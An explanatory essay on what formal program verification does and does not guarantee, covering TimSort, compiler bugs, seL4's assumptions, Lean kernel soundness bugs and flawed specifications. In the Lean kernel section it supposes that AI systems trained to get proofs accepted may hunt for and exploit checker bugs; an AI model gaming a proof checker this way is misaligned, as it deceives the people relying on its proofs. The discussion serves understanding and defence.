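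A statistical bound also applies only to the kind of use the testers sampled. If pilots start flying a new type of route, the inputs may change, and the earlier passed tests may be weak evidence of the new failure rate.

No experiment could measure whether formal verification achieves failure rates too low for testing to confirm, and Butler and Finelli did not conclude that it does. They wrote that, at such low rates, any choice between formal verification and running several versions of a program that vote on the output has to rest on extrapolation or on reasoning without experiments.

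### The TimSort bug

In 2015 Stijn de Gouw and his colleagues tried to prove that OpenJDK's version of TimSort was correct. OpenJDK is an open-source implementation of Java, and TimSort is a sorting program that Tim Peters designed for Python in 2002. De Gouw and de Boer put the number of computers, phones and cloud services that use TimSort well into the billions. The proof failed because the program had a bug, described in *Verifying OpenJDK's Sort Method for Generic Collections* (de Gouw, de Boer and colleagues, 2017).

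TimSort divides a list into runs, which are stretches already in order, and merges them. It records the lengths of the unmerged runs in a small array. According to comments in the code, each length should be greater than the next one and greater than the next two added together. If this invariant holds, the lengths grow so quickly from the end of the array to the start that sorting even the largest possible Java array needs at most 39 places, and the programmers had reserved 40.

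Whenever TimSort adds a run, a routine called mergeCollapse is supposed to restore the invariant, but it checks only the last three lengths. Suppose the lengths are 120, 80, 25 and 20, and a run of 30 arrives. Since 25 is less than 20 + 30, and also less than 30, the routine merges the runs of 25 and 20. This leaves 120, 80, 45 and 30. The last three lengths now satisfy the invariant, so the routine stops, even though the first three violate it because 120 is less than 80 + 45.

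TimSort still sorts the list if the invariant is broken once, but if this happens often enough, the lengths no longer fit in the array and the program crashes. The smallest list that causes a crash has more than 67 million items in a complicated arrangement and needs 41 places in the array. Extensive testing had not found the bug. Java's developers had responded to an earlier bug report by raising one array size from 19 to 24, without correcting the routine. De Gouw and colleagues report that writing a precise specification let them discover the broken invariant in an afternoon. They then used their analysis to construct a list that made TimSort crash.

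They repaired mergeCollapse by having it check one more length. Using KeY, a verification tool for Java, they proved that the repaired program always stops and never crashes. They had also planned to prove that the output is in order and contains the same items as the input, but put this off after finding the bug. *Formally Verifying an Efficient Sorter*, by Beckert, Sanders and colleagues, reports a complete proof in KeY for another fast sorting program.

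Python adopted the repair, but Java's developers kept the old routine and enlarged the array again. They chose the new size using a lemma in the 2015 paper, proved by hand, that two neighbouring lengths could never both break the invariant. Auger, Jugé and colleagues (2018) showed in *On the Worst-Case Complexity of TimSort* that the lemma was false. Runs of 109, 83, 25, 16, 8, 7, 26, 2 and 27, in that order, leave the lengths 109, 83, 56, 28 and 27. Two neighbouring lengths then break the invariant, because 109 is less than 83 + 56 and 83 is less than 56 + 28. Auger and colleagues also constructed a list that needed 50 places when Java had reserved 49, which crashed the program. Their counterexample did not affect the proof checked in KeY, because that proof was about the repaired routine. *A Verified Timsort C Implementation in Isabelle/HOL* (2018) separately checks, in another tool, that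 the repaired routine preserves the invariant.

A test that checked the invariant, and not just the output, could have found the violation with a list of 275 items, the total of the runs of 120, 80, 25, 20 and 30, rather than 67 million. Property-based testing makes such checks routine. The programmer states a property that should always hold, and a tool generates many inputs, usually at random, to look for one that violates it.

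The result still depends on which inputs the tool generates. In a list of random numbers, the natural runs are very short. TimSort extends them to the same minimum length, and runs of equal length do not break the invariant. To break it, the tool would have to generate lists with long runs of uneven length, and a programmer who believed the comments in the code had no particular reason to set it up that way.

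### What running a program can reveal

Brucker asks his readers to choose between two new aircraft. One has a formal proof of correctness but has never completed a test flight, and the other has completed more than 1,000 successful test flights. By the 3/n rule, 1,000 flights can't exclude a failure rate of 1 in 330, which no airline would accept. But those flights tested the real engines, wiring and software together, including everything that the first aircraft's proof assumed. Brucker recommends proving the most critical components correct and testing the whole system, partly to check that the real environment meets the proof's assumptions.

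One such assumption, from the newsletter essay, is that no other program is writing to the same file. If another program does write to it, a test on a real computer may expose the problem, but only if that program is running during the test.

As with the empty-list program, a trial run can expose a mistake in the specification. The essay includes a function that returns the item before x in a list, or the last item if x comes first. One clause of its postcondition required x to come first whenever the result equalled the last item. For the list a, r, x, r, the correct result is r, which is also the last item, but x comes third. The specification was therefore too strong, and a correct version of the function, run on this list, would have returned the right answer but violated the postcondition.

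The essay also argues that a little testing is more useful than a little proof work, because a few tests may find a real bug, whereas a partly finished proof often gives little benefit. In the essay's example, Dafny found a real error but also warned about an empty list that could never occur at that point. The programmer would have had to add hints to remove the warning.

Like Hoare, Dijkstra accepted that a proof depends on the machine behaving as the proof assumes. He advised programmers to state which properties of the machine's arithmetic their proofs rely on, and illustrated the point with a blunder of his own. When he and his colleagues implemented the programming language ALGOL 60, they decided that "x = y" should count as true even if x and y differed in the last stored digit. They hoped this would help with calculations in which rounding prevents an exact match. But it meant that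 a could equal b, and b could equal c, without a being equal to c. They soon found the operation almost useless and changed it back.

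## What must still be trusted once a proof has been checked?

After a proof assistant accepts a proof, people who rely on the program still have to trust the software that checked the proof, the compiler that translated the program and the machine that runs it. These are part of the proof's trusted base, which is everything that must work as assumed for the proof's conclusion to hold for the running program. Two papers attacking program verification, published in 1979 and 1988, started a long argument about how much trust a proof can replace.

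### Proofs that nobody reads

In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), De Millo, Lipton and Perlis argued that program verification was bound to fail because nobody would read the proofs. They said that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process. The author explains the proof to colleagues, referees examine it, readers restate it in their own terms, and others use the theorem in further work. In doing so, mathematicians find one another's mistakes. For example, Kempe published a proof in 1879 that four colours are enough to colour any map, and Heawood found a fatal flaw in it eleven years later.

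De Millo and colleagues thought that program proofs would never go through this process. They imagined a programmer who gives a 300-line program to an automatic verifier and returns hours later to a 20,000-line proof and the message "VERIFIED". The proof would be shallow algebra that nobody would show to a colleague, so the programmer would have to take it on faith. They also doubted that a verifier would ever return that message for a large program, because every large program has faults.

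McCarthy (1985), an American computer scientist who had called for machine-checked program proofs in 1962, replied that a computer can check any proof, because being checkable by computer is part of what makes something a proof. Programmers would then debug proofs instead of programs. When a proof failed, they would repair it or the program and try again, and this work, unlike testing, can be finished.

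With mechanical checking, people have to read only the theorem and the definitions it uses, not the 20,000 lines, but they also have to trust the checker. A proof assistant's kernel decides whether to accept a proof, and designers keep it small so that experts can read all of it. The same kernel checks every proof written for it, so it can go through something like the social process that De Millo and colleagues described. Lean's developers count more than 250,000 installations and 270,000 formalized theorems, and any user might notice a fault.

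Other parts of the 1979 objection still hold. Real specifications are long and peculiar (the payroll of the French national railway involved more than 3,000 pay rates) and change all the time. A small change to a program may require a new proof. The step from requirement to specification also remains informal.

De Millo and colleagues also feared that confidence in proofs would lead programmers to remove safeguards. The designers of Euclid, a language for verified programs, had made no special provision for handling run-time errors because they reasoned that verified programs should not have any. If something outside the proof failed, the program would have no safeguard against the resulting error.

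### Abstract programs and physical machines

The philosopher Fetzer (1988) argued in *Program Verification* that no proof can guarantee what a physical computer will do. He accepted that people can prove an algorithm correct, because an algorithm is an abstract structure like those in mathematics. But he argued that a running program is part of a physical system, and people can learn how such a system behaves only from experience.

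Many computer scientists were furious at Fetzer's article. Ten of them called it "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous" in *Editorial Process Verification* (Ardis, Basili and colleagues, 1989). They wrote that Fetzer had attacked a claim nobody made, since researchers had carefully stated the limits of their proofs, and that he had overlooked a large body of work applying formal methods to compilers, operating systems and hardware. Fetzer replied that he was attacking Hoare's published claim that deduction from a program's text can, in principle, reveal every consequence of running it. He added that real compilers and processors are physical things too, so a proof about their design leaves the same gap between what is proved and how they behave.

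Later that year the logician Jon Barwise, in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, traced the quarrel to the difference between a mathematical model and the thing it models. A theorem about a model holds of a real machine only as far as the model fits the machine, and usually nobody can prove that it fits. The same is true whenever people apply mathematics to the world. Three of Fetzer's critics, Bevier, Smith and Young, had pointed out that a physical logic gate doesn't always behave like the mathematical function it stands for. But they added that denying any relation between the two would also make physical science impossible. Barwise thought models of computers were better than most, because people build computers and know how they work.

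Fetzer's argument refutes the claim that a proof makes a physical machine's behaviour certain, but it gives no reason to trust a program proof less than an engineer's calculation that a bridge will stand. In *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, Paulson (2025) concludes that the argument works only against somebody who claims that verification makes testing unnecessary. Engineers need to know where the model and the machine might differ, and whether anyone has checked those places.

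### Arithmetic

Hoare's 1969 paper already dealt with one such difference, the limited range of numbers in a computer. A calculation overflows when its result is greater than the largest number, which Hoare called max. Some programs depend on what the machine does when this happens, so he offered three further axioms to choose from. The table shows them for a tiny machine whose only numbers are 0, 1, 2 and 3.

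| Treatment of overflow | Axiom | 3 + 1 | 2 + 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | max + 1 does not exist, and the program never completes the operation | no result | no result |
| Firm boundary | max + 1 = max | 3 | 3 |
| Modulo | max + 1 = 0 | 0 | 1 |

A proof that uses one of these axioms holds only on machines that satisfy it. Hoare wanted programmers to list the axiom among the program's preconditions, so that anyone moving the program to another machine would know what to check.

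Binary search finds an item in a sorted list by looking at the middle item, discarding the half that cannot contain the target, and repeating. In his 1986 book *Programming Pearls*, Jon Bentley proved a version correct and then tested it. Bloch (2006) reported in *Extra, Extra* that Bentley's version contained a bug, as did his own version in Java's standard library. The Java bug had gone unnoticed for about nine years.

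The fault is in the line that finds the middle:

```
mid = (low + high) / 2
```

Suppose the list has 1.5 billion items, numbered from 0. The first middle position is 749,999,999. If the target comes later, low becomes 750,000,000 while high is still 1,499,999,999. Their sum is 2,249,999,999, but Java's ordinary integers only go up to 2,147,483,647. The sum wraps around to −2,044,967,297, so mid is negative, and the program crashes when it looks for an item at a negative position.

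Bentley's proof relied on this line setting the middle to the average of the two ends, rounded down. This holds for ordinary whole numbers, and it held in practice in the 1980s, when nobody had lists of a billion items. One repair is to write low + (high − low) / 2, which never produces a number greater than high.

A proof of partial correctness would not have caught the bug in Java, even with the right axiom for overflow. When the sum wraps around, Java's search always crashes before returning an answer, so it never returns a wrong one. To catch the bug, the proof would also have to show that the program finishes without an error.

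### The language and the compiler

Bloch's article suggested a different repair for C programs, which also turned out to be wrong. It added the two numbers first and dealt with the overflow afterwards, but a reader pointed out in 2008 that the C standard leaves the result of such an overflow undefined, meaning that any behavior is allowed.

*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) counts 191 kinds of undefined behaviour in the 1999 version of C and another 52 kinds of unspecified behaviour, where the compiler may choose between several options and need not choose consistently. At the time, three major compilers treated x + 1 > x as true for every signed integer x, yet when they added 1 to the largest integer, they got the most negative one. No axiom that gives this sum a fixed value fits both results. A proof about a C program therefore has to show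 that such an overflow never happens.

To reason about a program, a verifier needs a formal description of what each command in the language means. If the description is wrong, the proof concerns a slightly different language from the one the compiler translates. Yang and colleagues warn that these descriptions are complex and easy to get wrong.

The compiler can also break a correct program. In one of Yang and colleagues' examples, a C function tests whether 1 is greater than 255 and should return 0, for false. A version of the GCC compiler distributed with Ubuntu Linux translated the function into code that returned 1.

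Researchers found compiler errors with Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs. Each program avoids undefined behaviour, so it has only one correct result, and it ends by printing a number calculated from its variables. The researchers compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the numbers. If the numbers differed, at least one compiler had made a mistake, and with three or more compilers a majority vote suggested which. Over three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others.

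One of those compilers was CompCert, which Leroy and his colleagues had proved correct with a proof assistant. Csmith found errors in the parts of CompCert that the proof did not cover, and some of them caused it to produce wrong code. But the researchers wrote that "the middle-end bugs we found in all other compilers are absent" from CompCert. Its proof covers the middle end, the part of a compiler that rewrites a program to make it faster. The passage appears in *a clever way to find compiler bugs* (2019), a post on the blog of Richard Lipton, who co-wrote the 1979 attack.

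This is good evidence for verification, because the same method found middle-end bugs in every unverified compiler tested. But the evidence doesn't cover the whole language, because Csmith's programs contained no strings, recursion or floating-point numbers.

### Unverified code around the proof

Most verified programs exchange data with code that nobody has verified. Distributed systems, in which several computers cooperate over a network, depend heavily on such code. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three systems with machine-checked proofs. By reading and testing the code, they found 16 bugs. Some crashed servers, some returned incorrect results to clients, and some invalidated the guarantees the proofs were supposed to give.

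The bugs came from false assumptions about things outside the verified code. MIT's *Study of correctness of verified systems*, a set of lecture notes on the paper, sorts the weak points by location:

| Location | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Interface with unverified code | The verified part relies on the operating system, for example to send messages over the network, and expects something that the operating system does not guarantee |
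| Verification tools | The verifier, or the way people run it, is faulty, so a failed proof may look like a success |
| Specification | It promises too little or too much, for example about whether the system may carry out the same request twice |

Fonseca and colleagues studied only three systems, all research projects, so the 16 bugs they found don't show how many a verified system usually has. Their study does suggest that testers should focus on the interfaces and the specification, which are much smaller than the whole system.

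A more recent experiment tested lean-zip, a version of the widely used compression library zlib. Ten AI agents had written the program, along with proofs in Lean. One of the main theorems states that compressing data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing the result gives back the original.

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, an essay from April 2026, describes an attempt to break lean-zip by fuzzing it, which means running it on huge numbers of generated inputs. An AI agent, a version of Anthropic's Claude, ran the tests. The experimenter first removed the theorems and documentation, so that the agent would not find out that the code was verified and then give up early. The agent ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, used tools that detect misuse of memory, and wrote 48 files modelled on known attacks on zlib.

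In 105,823,818 runs, the agent found no memory faults in lean-zip's own code. Memory faults, such as writing past the end of the space reserved for some data, have caused many of zlib's security problems. But the agent found two bugs in code the proofs did not cover.

One bug was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses. When a program allocates an array, the runtime adds 24 bytes to the requested size. If that size is close to the largest 64-bit number, the sum overflows, as in Bloch's binary search, and wraps around to a small number. The runtime then reserves far too little space, and the program can write past the end of it. The bug affected every version of Lean 4 up to that time, and a fix was awaiting approval when the essay appeared.

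The other bug was in lean-zip's archive parser, which reads the headers of ZIP files and is not covered by any theorem. The parser used the size stated in a file's header without comparing it with the size of the file. A tiny file whose header stated an enormous size could therefore make the program run out of memory and crash. The standard unzip program checks the size first.

It is unclear how much of the good result is due to the proofs. The unverified archive parser also had no memory faults of its own, which suggests that writing the program in Lean prevented many of them. The experiment included no unverified Lean version of zlib for comparison. The 3/n rule requires inputs drawn at random from ordinary use. Fuzzers do not choose inputs that way, so the 105 million runs do not imply a failure rate of at most 1 in 35 million.

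### Hardware, and what the seL4 proofs assume

The developers of seL4 have described their trusted base in unusual detail. seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls the hardware and keeps programs from interfering with one another. The developers used the proof assistant Isabelle to prove that seL4's C code meets a specification of everything the microkernel should do. They also proved security properties, including that one program cannot read another's secrets.

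The original report, *seL4*, assumed that the compiler, the assembly code, the hardware and the boot code were correct. Since then, the compiler has no longer had to be trusted on some types of processor, because an automatic tool proves that seL4's compiled machine code matches its C code. This proof doesn't show that the compiler is correct for all programs, but it should fail if the compiler makes a mistake that affects seL4.

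The current list is in seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*:

| Part | Assumption |
|---|---|
| Assembly code | About 340 lines for ARM processors, which the developers wrote by hand, are correct |
| Boot code | About 1,200 lines load the microkernel and leave it in a proper starting state |
| Processor | It behaves as the formal model predicts, nobody has tampered with it, and it runs within its operating conditions |
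| Caches and address translation | The assembly code manages them correctly, so they do not affect the microkernel's behaviour |
| Virtual memory | The developers identified every condition needed for the microkernel's own use of memory to be safe |
| Devices that access memory directly | There are none, or they do not overwrite the microkernel |
| Leaks of information (secrecy proof only) | The model includes every channel through which secrets could escape |
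| Logic and prover | The axioms of the logic are consistent, and Isabelle checked this proof correctly |

The developers know that the assumption about leaks is false. A program can sometimes learn a secret by measuring how long an operation takes, and their model leaves out time. The theorem is still true, but it rules out only leaks through the channels in the model.

Some of the assumptions restrict how people can use seL4. Network cards and disk controllers often write to memory without going through the processor. When such a device is present, the guarantees hold only if somebody has also verified the software that controls it. Other assumptions concern physics, since a cosmic ray can change a value in memory even when the code has been proved correct.

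With the assumptions listed, somebody who wants to trust seL4 can concentrate on a few short pieces of code and some facts about the hardware, instead of reading many thousands of lines. The developers have reviewed the unproved code by hand. They believe that further proofs could cover the assembly code, the boot code and hardware management, and that the difficulty is combining all these proofs in one framework. Some assumptions about the physical world will always remain.

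The developers of seL4 also continue to test it. One of them, Gerwin Klein, told Paulson that the team tests the code that the proofs assume is correct, as well as unverified configurations of seL4. The team also measures speed and timing, and tries seL4 with other software. It tests even the verified code, to confirm that the functions offered to programmers are the intended ones. Paulson adds that the evidence so far suggests that people do not find bugs in the verified code itself.

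### The proof checker

seL4's developers consider a mistake by Isabelle very unlikely, and advise anyone worried about the proof to worry about the other assumptions first. Isabelle's design supports this view. Only a small part of it can create theorems, so a bug in the rest of the software may prevent a proof but can't make a false one pass. A separate, smaller program can also recheck the proofs.

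Automatic verifiers often have a larger trusted base. Dafny users, for instance, must trust the code that turns a program into formulas and the solver that decides whether the formulas hold. Lean's developers describe Dafny's trusted base as "vast". Their own automatic prover, grind, produces an ordinary Lean proof whenever it succeeds, and the kernel checks it. If the proof is wrong, the kernel should reject it.

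The kernel itself can be wrong. On 25 July 2026, for example, Ramana Kumar published an apparent Lean proof that the Collatz conjecture is false. The conjecture is that any positive whole number will eventually reach 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and otherwise triple it and add 1. Mathematicians have long believed this but never proved it. Lean's kernel accepted the disproof, and Lean reported that it used no axioms.

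Lean assigns every piece of data a type, and its logic depends on the kernel checking types correctly. Brossard (2026), in *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*, explains that the fault arose in certain complicated definitions, where the kernel failed to check that an expression for extracting part of a data structure matched the kind of structure involved. Somebody could exploit this to make the kernel treat data of one type as another, and then prove any statement, including 0 = 1. Three days after Kumar published the proof, another programmer traced it to the bug. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, wrote the missing check the same day, and a corrected test version was available the next. Brossard advises organizations that rely on Lean for security to recheck their existing proofs with the corrected kernel.

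The bug affected every version of Lean 4 up to that point, and years of ordinary use had not exposed it. People who are honestly trying to prove a theorem rarely write the strange definitions that trigger such a bug. Someone who only wants the kernel to accept a statement may look for those definitions, and so may an AI system trained to get proofs accepted. De Moura said that "this is going to keep happening", because AI systems are good at exploiting such bugs.

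One defence against bugs in a kernel is to check the same proof with other kernels written independently. Lean's main kernel is written in C++, and programmers have written several others, including nanoda and nanobruijn in Rust and lean4lean in Lean itself. If one kernel accepts a proof and another rejects it, at least one of them has a bug. Lean's developers run a public website where anyone can submit a kernel for comparison.

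But the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture also passed nanoda. Different people had written software that failed on the same input, as happened with the separately written programs that Knight and Leveson tested. A second kernel therefore adds less assurance than it would if the two failed independently, particularly if its programmer followed the design of the first. It still protects against mistakes that only one kernel contains, because a proof has to pass both.

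Another Lean fault, this one outside the kernel, became public in September 2026. The security company Trail of Bits described it in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*. The fault was in a function that cuts a piece out of a text. Lean has both a logical definition of this function, which the kernel uses in proofs, and compiled code, which runs faster. For certain extreme inputs, the logical definition gave an empty text and the compiled code gave the whole original text. Lean users can choose to let a proof rely on the result of running compiled code, so Trail of Bits could combine the two answers to get a contradiction, from which anything can be proved. The company used it to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines, while Anthropic's genuine formalization of the theorem has 13 million.

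When a proof relies on compiled code, Lean adds an axiom stating that the code gave the right answer. Anyone who lists the axioms behind the theorem will see it and know that the compiler is part of the trusted base. The list for the July proof contained no such axiom. Lean's developers fixed a related memory fault within about three hours of the report and made the two versions of the function agree five days after the report. Trail of Bits still called for more work on alternative kernels.

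Somebody could also prove a checker correct. The specification would require the checker to accept a proof only if every step follows the rules of the logic. Trying to prove this about Lean's kernel would probably have exposed the missing check, just as trying to verify TimSort exposed its broken invariant. Since lean4lean is written in Lean, people can state and prove theorems about it in Lean.

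Even if a checker is verified, people must still trust whichever checker accepted the proof about it, which can be a different one, as well as the compiler and processor that the verified checker needs. The logic itself might also be inconsistent, in which case a checker could follow every rule and still accept a false statement. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that a consistent logic capable of ordinary arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, so a proof that a checker never accepts a contradiction must assume something beyond the logic that the checker implements. Most mathematicians accept such assumptions without much worry, and seL4's developers remark that if theirs were false, the problem for mathematics would be much bigger than the problem for one operating system.

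## How do specifications come to say the wrong thing?

Even if the proof checker, the compiler and the machine all work perfectly, a verified program can do the wrong thing if its specification is wrong. The specification may allow too much or apply to no case. It may also depend on a false assumption about the program's surroundings, or use a definition that doesn't mean what readers expect. If the original request was ambiguous, the specification may capture a meaning the requester did not intend.

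### Specifications that are too weak

Hoare's division program has the postcondition x = r + y·q and r < y. This program meets it too:

```
x := 0; y := 1; r := 0; q := 0
```

Suppose the specification for a division program requires only that x = r + y·q and r < y when the program stops. A program that sets x, q and r to 0 and y to 1 meets this specification, because 0 = 0 + 1·0 and 0 < 1. It stops on every input, so it also passes a proof of total correctness. But if x is 7 and y is 2 at the start, it gives a quotient of 0 and a remainder of 0 instead of 3 and 1.

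The postcondition refers to the values of x and y at the end, and nothing forbids the program from changing them. One repair is to give names to the initial values:

{x = x₀ and y = y₀ and y₀ > 0} S {x₀ = r + y₀·q and r < y₀}

The names x₀ and y₀ occur only in the assertions, so the program cannot assign to them. For inputs 7 and 2, the cheating program would now meet the specification only if 7 equaled 0 + 2·0. Hoare's program never assigns to x or y, so its proof still works once the programmer adds x = x₀ and y = y₀ to the invariant.

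Another repair is to forbid changes to x and y, but some correct programs overwrite their inputs. The greatest common divisor program does so when it reduces 12 and 8 to 4 and 4. If its postcondition were "x is the greatest common divisor of x and y", a program that set both to 1 would satisfy it. Here too, the specification has to mention the initial values of x and y.

The repaired division specification still depends on Hoare's assumption that all variables hold non-negative numbers. In a language with negative numbers, the specification would allow 7 divided by 2 to give a quotient of 4 and a remainder of −1, because 7 = −1 + 2·4 and −1 is less than 2. It would also allow a quotient of 1,000 and a remainder of −1,993. Adding the clause 0 ≤ r leaves only the right answer.

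Expert reviewers can miss gaps in a specification. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) describes a Dafny specification, written by GPT-4, for finding the elements common to two lists. It required the result to contain only items that appear in both lists, with no repeats. Reviewers had labelled it "strong", but an empty result always satisfies it, because it doesn't require every item the lists share to appear in the result.

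### Vacuous specifications

Suppose a shop's software has a function that takes a price and a discount rate and returns the reduced price. Its author treats the rate as a percentage and writes the precondition 1 ≤ rate ≤ 100. Later a colleague who thinks of rates as fractions adds 0 ≤ rate < 1. No number satisfies both, so the function's contract (its precondition and postcondition) is vacuous, and a verifier would accept even a function that returned −5 for every price.

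Verifying code that calls the function exposes the mistake, because the verifier requires a proof that the precondition holds at the call, and there isn't one. But if only unverified code calls the function, no verifier checks the precondition. Many of the bugs Fonseca and colleagues found were at the boundary between verified and unverified code.

Circuit designers use model checking, in which software explores every state that a finite model of a design can reach. A typical property is that every request eventually receives an acknowledgement. To check it, engineers also have to model whatever sends the requests. If their model mistakenly never sends one, the property holds vacuously, even for a circuit that cannot acknowledge anything.

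Ilan Beer and colleagues at IBM reported in *Efficient Detection of Vacuity in ACTL Formulas* (1997) that typically 20% of the formulas in the first verification runs of a new hardware design passed vacuously. In their experience, a vacuous pass always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the model of the environment. Without a check for vacuity, the engineers would have counted those passes as successes. The 20% figure reflects one company's experience with early runs and does not estimate how many finished specifications are vacuous.

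### Wrong assumptions about the environment

A program's guarantees usually depend on what other people and machines do. In security protocols, which are rules for exchanging messages safely, much can depend on a single assumption about those people and machines.

In 1978, Roger Needham and Michael Schroeder published a protocol for two people on a network to confirm each other's identity. It uses public-key encryption, in which anybody can lock a message for Bob but only Bob can unlock it. Alice sends Bob her name and a new random number, locked for Bob. Bob replies with her number and a random number of his own, locked for Alice. Alice then returns Bob's number, locked for Bob. Each has now shown that they can unlock a message meant for them, and only the two of them should know the two numbers.

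In *A Logic of Authentication* (1989), Michael Burrows, Martín Abadi and Needham derived this conclusion in a formal logic of what each participant is entitled to believe. They allowed for hostile intruders on the network, but wrote that they did not try to deal with untrustworthy participants or the unauthorized release of secrets. The proof therefore assumed that anyone Alice chose to talk to would follow the rules.

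Gavin Lowe dropped that assumption in 1995. Suppose that Mallory is a legitimate user of the network, but a dishonest one, and that Alice starts an ordinary conversation with him:

| Step | Sender | Recipient | Contents | Who can unlock it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alice | Mallory | Alice's name and her number | Mallory |
| 2 | Mallory, posing as Alice | Bob | Alice's name and her number | Bob |
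| 3 | Bob | Alice, by way of Mallory | Alice's number and Bob's number | Alice |
| 4 | Alice | Mallory | Bob's number | Mallory |
| 5 | Mallory, posing as Alice | Bob | Bob's number | Bob |

Mallory cannot read the message in step 3, but he can pass it on. Alice thinks it is Mallory's reply, so she decrypts it and sends him Bob's number. At the end, Bob believes that he is talking to Alice and that only the two of them know the numbers, but Mallory knows both. If Bob were a bank, Mallory could send him instructions in Alice's name.

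Lowe repaired the protocol by including Bob's name in the message in step 3. Alice would expect Mallory's name there, see Bob's, and stop. In 1996 Lowe used a model checker that found the original attack automatically and found no attacks on the repaired protocol.

The assumption that all participants are honest was easier to defend in 1978, when a network might connect only colleagues who trusted one another. The protocol stayed the same for 17 years, while networks grew to include strangers. The 1989 derivation is still valid if all participants are honest.

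The proof about WPA2, the standard that protects most Wi-Fi networks, went wrong in a different way. When a phone joins a network, it exchanges four messages with the access point to agree on a new encryption key. In 2005 Changhua He and colleagues proved that this handshake keeps the key secret and assures each side of the other's identity.

After the third message, the phone installs the key (starts encrypting with it) and sets a packet counter to its starting value. For each packet, the key and the counter together determine a stream of digits that disguises it. No two packets may use the same stream. Suppose the stream is 471 and encryption adds it to the message digit by digit, without carrying. The message 253 becomes 624, and the message 809 becomes 270. An eavesdropper who knows or guesses the first message can subtract 253 from 624 to get 471, then subtract 471 from 270 to read the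 second message.

In *Key Reinstallation Attacks* (2017), Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens showed how to force such a repeat. An attacker blocks the fourth message, which the phone sends. The access point receives no reply, so it sends the third message again. The phone then installs the same key again and resets the counter, so the next packets use the same streams as earlier ones. Every Wi-Fi device that Vanhoef and Piessens tested was vulnerable to some variant of the attack.

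The attack is consistent with the 2005 proof, because the attacker never learns the key and cannot pose as either side in the handshake. But the proof modeled only how the two sides agree on a key, not how a device installs and uses it. A separate proof about the encryption method assumed that a device never uses the same counter value twice with one key. Both proofs were correct, but nobody had proved that the handshake upheld that assumption. Manufacturers fixed the problem by preventing devices from reinstalling a key already in use. In 2020 Cas Cremers, Benjamin Kiesl and Niklas Medinger published a formal analysis of WPA2 that included key installation, and proved that the corrected version resists these attacks.

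### Wrong definitions

A formal statement can look right and still mean something unexpected, because its meaning depends on definitions elsewhere. Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, is the claim that no positive whole numbers x, y and z satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ if n is at least 3. In June 2023, members of a forum for Lean users argued about how long it would take to formalize the proof, in a discussion titled *Will FLT be formalized soon?* Lars Ericson, who wrote the opening post, had suggested that the mathematician Terence Tao might do it in two weeks, and that nobody would need faith to accept the result.

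Jireh Loreaux replied with a joke proof a few lines long. The theorem in his file looks exactly like Fermat's Last Theorem. But a few lines earlier, the file redefines powers so that every power equals 1, and gives this definition a high enough priority that Lean uses it instead of the usual one. The theorem therefore means only that 1 + 1 is not equal to 1. Loreaux suggested hiding the definition among 500 files of Lean code, where a reader would be unlikely to notice it.

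Kyle Miller, another member, posted a version that instructs Lean to replace any theorem named FLT with the statement "True", which Lean proves at once. When he asked Lean to list the axioms behind the theorem, it listed none. Listing the axioms exposed the "proof" of the same theorem that Trail of Bits published in 2026, but it does not detect a changed definition.

A specification can be wrong even when nobody intends to deceive. Oliver Nash pointed out that Lean accepts 12³ − (10³ + 9³) = 0, which looks like a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem. The left-hand side is 1,728 − 1,729, which is −1 in ordinary arithmetic, but Lean's standard subtraction for non-negative whole numbers gives 0 whenever the true answer would be negative. A programmer who writes "a − b = 0" to mean "a equals b" has written a specification that is too weak, because it also holds when a is less than b.

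The statement of Fermat's Last Theorem uses only powers, addition and comparison, so Loreaux expected people to accept a genuine formal proof quickly. Statements that use more specialized definitions take longer to check. It can also be hard to know what the original author meant, as it was for two problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős.

### Erdős problem 124

Thomas Bloom runs a website that collects the problems Erdős posed. The public collection *Formal Conjectures* states many open conjectures in Lean, partly to clarify what they mean and partly to give automatic provers problems to work on.

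Problem 124 starts with a set of whole numbers, each at least 3, called bases. For every base d, calculate 1/(d − 1). The total must be at least 1. The bases 3, 4 and 7 qualify, because 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. Now list the powers of each base:

| Base | Powers |
|---|---|
| 3 | 1, 3, 9, 27, … |
| 4 | 1, 4, 16, 64, … |
| 7 | 1, 7, 49, 343, … |

Is every sufficiently large whole number a sum of entries from these lists, using each entry at most once? For example, 15 is 9 + 4 + 1 + 1.

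In November 2025 Boris Alexeev gave the Lean version of this question to Aristotle, Harmonic's AI system. It found a proof without human help, and Lean accepted it. The answer is yes, and a short argument shows why. In order, the entries are 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16 and so on. If the entries used so far can make every number from 0 to S, and the next entry, x, is at most S + 1, then adding x extends the range to S + x. So it is enough to show that every entry is at most one more than the sum of the entries before it.

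For a base d, the powers are 1, d, d², …. If dᵐ is the first power that is at least x, the powers below x add up to (dᵐ − 1)/(d − 1), which is at least (x − 1)/(d − 1). Summing over all the bases gives at least x − 1, because the fractions 1/(d − 1) total at least 1.

This argument depends on the 1 at the start of each list. Without the 1s, each base contributes one less and the total may fall short. For example, the bases 3, 4 and 7 can no longer make 1, 2, 5, 6, 8 or 15. In 1996, Erdős, Stefan Burr, Ronald Graham and Wen-Ching Winnie Li had asked the harder question of whether only finitely many numbers are lost when the 1s, or any fixed number of powers from the start of each list, are left out. This version also needs a condition on common factors, because without the 1s, bases that are all multiples of 3 can only make multiples of 3.

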